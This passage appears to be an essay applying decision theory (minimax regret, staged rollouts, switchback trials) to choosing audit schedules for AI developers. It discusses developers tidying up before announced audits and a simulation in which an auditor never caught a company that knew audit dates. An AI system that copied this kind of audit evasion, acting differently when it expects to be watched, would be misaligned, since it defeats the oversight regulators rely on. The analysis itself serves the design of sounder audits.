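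The minimax-regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is random audits. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, likes this rule because a policy whose largest regret is small is never far from the best, whatever the facts. An older rule, minimax, compares policies only by their worst loss. It also leads to random audits, whose worst loss is 50, compared with 60 and 100 for the other two policies.

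The table also shows the value of finding out whether developers prepare. At a 30% chance of preparation, random audits have the lowest expected loss, 43. A regulator who knew the truth would choose random audits if developers prepare and fixed audits if they don't, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 36. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 7. A real study would be worth less because it can be wrong. If it gave the right answer 80% of the time, the expected loss would fall only to 40.4, so the study would be worth 2.6.

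A regulator that uses regret can also put a value on research. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of learning something by how far it reduces the largest regret. By that measure, knowing whether developers prepare is worth 10 here, because the regulator could then always choose the best policy.

### Changing one number

Suppose that evaluators who stay all year are very good at catching developers who tidy up, so the loss for continuous audits in the first row falls from 60 to 20. The largest regret is then 80 for fixed audits, 30 for random audits and 25 for continuous audits, which makes continuous audits the best choice by this measure.

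Random audits are still the better choice under the other rules. Their worst loss is 50, compared with 55 for continuous audits. At a 30% chance of preparation, their expected loss is 43, compared with 44.5 for continuous audits. Continuous audits have the lower expected loss only when that chance is above one in three.

The regulator should find out how sure it is of that one entry before arguing about which rule is right. With the other numbers unchanged, random audits have the lowest maximum regret unless the entry falls below 25. The entry is therefore much more worth researching than, for example, the exact loss from random audits when developers prepare, which would have to rise from 50 to above 85 to change the choice.

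Regret can also make the choice between two policies depend on a third that the regulator won't adopt, which seems odd. In the changed table, fixed audits are a poor option by this rule, with a largest regret of 80. But if their loss with developers who don't prepare were 20 instead of 30, the largest regrets would be 30 for random audits and 35 for continuous ones, so the regulator would switch from continuous to random audits. Expected loss is the better guide when a regulator can defend even a rough range for the chance that developers will prepare, and regret is most useful when nobody can defend one.

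### Choosing an audit rate with little evidence

Manski's study of searches shows how much a planner can conclude from very little evidence. Suppose a regulator audits each developer in a random 20% of quarters, and violations occur in 10% of quarters. The regulator knows that more audits don't cause more violations, but it doesn't know how many violations they prevent. An audit costs $5 million, punishment costs nothing, and a violation does $100 million of harm unless an audit stops it.

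The regulator can rule out any audit rate below 20%. At the current violation rate, an audit prevents $10 million of harm on average, twice its cost, and auditing less could only make violations more common.

How far to go above 20% depends on the rule. Under minimax, the regulator should audit every developer every quarter. Under minimax regret, the best rate is

(*aq* + *cr*)/(*aq* + *c*) = (10 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 73%,

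where *r* is the current audit rate and *q* the current violation rate. This balances two possible mistakes. If a rate just above 20% would have stopped all violations, the regulator wastes up to $2.7 million a quarter per developer on unnecessary audits. If violations continue at 73% but would have stopped at a slightly higher rate, the unaudited quarters cause $2.7 million of avoidable harm on average.

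The answer changes if auditors arrive only after the harm is done, because audits can then reduce harm only by deterrence, whose strength is unknown. With the same figures, minimax leaves the rate at 20%, and minimax regret is no help, since every rate from 20% upwards has the same largest regret. An auditor who can stop a violation in progress is therefore easier to justify than one who reviews the past. (The model assumes that auditors catch every violation they look for, which makes frequent audits look better than they are.)

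### Dividing people between policies

So far the regulator has applied one policy to everybody. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) argues that it is often better to divide people between policies. Manski imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, that infects a whole community. There are two treatments, one of which works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the community is certain to save half. Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either choice. But if some people fall ill later, dividing the first patients also lets doctors learn which treatment works in time to save all the later ones.

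He also gives a formula for the share of people who should get something new. Let *W* be the known value of the existing policy, and let *L* and *U* be the lowest and highest possible values of the new one. When *W* lies between *L* and *U*, the share that minimises the largest regret is

(*U* − *W*)/(*U* − *L*).

Suppose an AI developer scores its old model at 60 points per user, benefits minus harms, and thinks the new one could score anywhere from −40 to 80. Under the formula, the developer gives the new model to (80 − 60)/(80 + 40), or one sixth, of users. If the new model scores 80, the other five sixths each miss out on 20 points, an average of 16.7 across all users. If it scores −40, the one sixth who have it each lose 100 points, which also averages 16.7 across all users. Keeping everybody on the old model risks a regret of 20 points per user, and moving everybody to the new one risks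 100.

The other rules usually put everyone on the same policy. A developer that minimises expected loss gives everyone the model with the better average, unless it is averse to risk. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that a planner who looks only at the worst outcome also puts everyone on the same policy. In this example, that planner would never give anyone the new model, because its worst score is below 60.

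Manski recommends applying the formula again whenever new evidence arrives. His example is a summer course that might help pupils stay in high school. Without the course, pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average. With it, the average could be anything from 0 to 4, so 32.5% of pupils should get the course at first. After a year, 90% of the pupils who took the course have completed their first year of high school, which puts the average between 0.9 and 3.9 and raises the share to 40%. In later years the share rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the results show that the course is better.

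A staged release usually starts far smaller than this. A first wave of 1% fits the formula only if the largest possible loss is 99 times the largest possible gain. But a small start can make sense, because a million users are enough to reveal most common harms and everyone else loses little by waiting another week. Manski's rule treats each period separately, so it leaves out the benefit of waiting for information. It is a better guide to how far to expand when evidence arrives slowly.

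The formula also leaves out the cost of running two policies at once. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes an exception for large fixed costs. A developer running two models needs extra computing power, and a regulator with two kinds of audit needs two sets of procedures.

### Two objections to dividing people

Giving a new policy to only some people limits harm only if the harm stays with those people. Manski's own counterexample is climate change. Governments could try different rules on different companies, but everyone shares one atmosphere. Some harms from AI are similar. Suppose 1 in 100,000 users wanted to build a biological weapon. Releasing a dangerous model to a sixth of 100 million users would give it to about 167 such people. One of them could be enough to carry out an attack, so the limited release would not cut the possible deaths to a sixth.

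Learning from the first wave also helps less when harm is irreversible, because the developer can't undo a mistake that has already killed people. The formula isn't useful for this kind of risk.

The other objection is that people in the same position should get the same treatment. Manski distinguishes equal treatment before the draw from equal treatment after it. A lottery provides only the first, because everyone has the same chance but people get different results. Societies already accept random selection for jury service, tax audits and airport searches. Medical ethics also permits randomised trials if doctors don't know which treatment is better.

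Law or custom sometimes requires the same policy for everyone. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) calculates the loss from this requirement by comparing the largest regret with and without it.

By the reasoning in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, the requirement raises the largest regret in the release example from 16.7 to 20, because the developer would have to keep everyone on the old model. The increase is greatest when the possible gain and loss are equal, because dividing people between the old and new models then halves the largest regret.

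The regulator can answer the fairness objection more easily with audits. In the changed table, putting three of six developers on random audits and three on continuous ones lowers the largest regret from 25 to 17.5, if the developers count equally and do not affect one another. The three with evaluators on site all year might reasonably complain, but the two groups can swap the following year, so every developer eventually gets the same treatment.

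### A trial with six developers

Dividing developers by lottery also creates an experiment, though a very small one. If a regulator draws three of the six companies in the White House accord for unannounced audits, there are 20 possible draws, so the one-sided p-value can't be smaller than 0.05. The next most extreme result gives 0.10. According to *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018), this kind of test needs at least three groups on each side to have any chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

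A trial with three companies in each group could easily miss even a large effect. Suppose surprise audits cut the average violation rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and rates follow an exponential distribution across companies. All three companies given surprise audits would then have lower rates than all three others only about a third of the time.

The six companies also differ greatly: Nvidia mainly sells chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to their models. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that tests based on redrawing the lottery work badly when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than the rest. With only three companies treated and three untreated, that could easily happen by chance. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) adjusts the test to handle differences between groups better, but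 the adjusted test works well only with at least four treated groups and about as many control groups.

### Switching developers between schedules

It is better to switch each developer between schedules and compare it with itself, which technology companies call a switchback experiment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way of setting fares. Drivers in the same city affect each other's business, so the company switches the whole city between the old and new fares at random times. The method also suits experiments with few participants who may respond differently from one another.

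A regulator could toss a coin for each developer at the start of every quarter to decide whether any audit that quarter comes with a month's notice or none. With six developers, this would give 48 separate tosses over two years.

The precision of the result depends on the number of draws, and collecting more data between draws does little to make up for having few. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, describe a fare experiment with 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which provides only 20 independent assignments. Similarly, a regulator who reads a million logs from one quarter learns a lot about that quarter but still has only one draw.

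The main difficulty is carry-over, which occurs when an earlier schedule still affects behaviour after a switch. The effect of a temporary fare rise typically fades within an hour or two, according to Bojinov and colleagues. A developer that automated its monitoring because of surprise audits might keep it running for months after the audits stop.

Suppose violations would eventually settle at 10% of a developer's logs with notice of audits and 4% without, a difference of 6 percentage points. When the schedule changes, the developer's violation rate moves half of the remaining distance to its new long-run level each quarter. The table shows the average difference a trial would measure in the last quarter of each block.

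| Length of each block | Draws in two years, six developers | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 48 | 3.0 points |
| Half a year | 24 | 4.5 points |
| A year | 12 | 5.6 points |

Longer blocks show the lasting effect more accurately, but they leave fewer draws. Half-year blocks seem a reasonable compromise, with the regulator ignoring the first quarter of each block.

Liu and Zhong also provide a test for carry-over, which checks whether results late in one block depend on the draw for the block before. If they do, the regulator knows it has ignored too short a period. If the test finds nothing, the experiment may have been too small to reveal carry-over. Liu and Zhong therefore advise deciding before the trial starts how much to ignore.

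Developers may also react to a schedule before it begins. If a company knows in March that there will be only announced audits from April to June, it might postpone a risky change until April. The regulator should therefore make each draw just before its block starts.

News that passes between companies is harder to handle. A developer on announced audits may prepare more carefully after hearing what an unannounced audit found at a rival. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026), which develops designs for several participants that switch repeatedly, leaves such spillovers to future research. The regulator could switch all six companies at once, as the ride-hailing company switches a whole city, but half-year blocks would allow only four draws in two years, too few for a useful test.

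### Measuring the result and acting on it

The auditors' findings are a bad outcome measure for such a trial, because advance notice changes what they see. The regulator needs evidence that the developer can't shape, like the evidence mystery shoppers provided in Chile. It could draw one log from each of 60 random days in every block, using records that staff can't alter. A separate team would then read the logs without knowing which schedule applied. Most of those days would have no auditor on site, so the logs would show how the developer behaves when it isn't expecting anyone. Tests of the live service from ordinary accounts would provide a second measure.

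A result that falls short of statistical significance is no reason to keep fixed audits. Manski criticises keeping an existing policy until a test rejects it, because the test treats the two possible mistakes unequally and does not account for how much damage each would do. Suppose the trial favours random audits with a p-value of 0.10. In the original loss table, fixed audits are better only if the chance that developers prepare is below one in six. If a regulator put that chance at 30% before the trial, the result should raise its estimate, so it should choose random audits and keep collecting data in case it is wrong.

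### What simulations can add

Simulations take far fewer resources than trials, and a regulator can use them to reject a policy before applying it to any developer. All of Burnat and Davidson's experiments run on a laptop in under a minute, and their simulated auditor never caught a company that knew the audit dates. There is little point in trying a policy on real companies if it fails against such a simple simulated one.

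Success in a simulation is much weaker evidence. Burnat and Davidson say that their measures of exposure do not estimate harm to society. They also chose the company's five tricks themselves, so an auditor that defeats all of them may still fail against a different one.

A simulation also cannot show how likely developers are to prepare, because whoever writes it has to supply that probability. It can show how the best policy changes as the probability varies, as the loss table does on a smaller scale. The probability has to come from trials, or from logs of what developers did in the weeks before auditors arrived.
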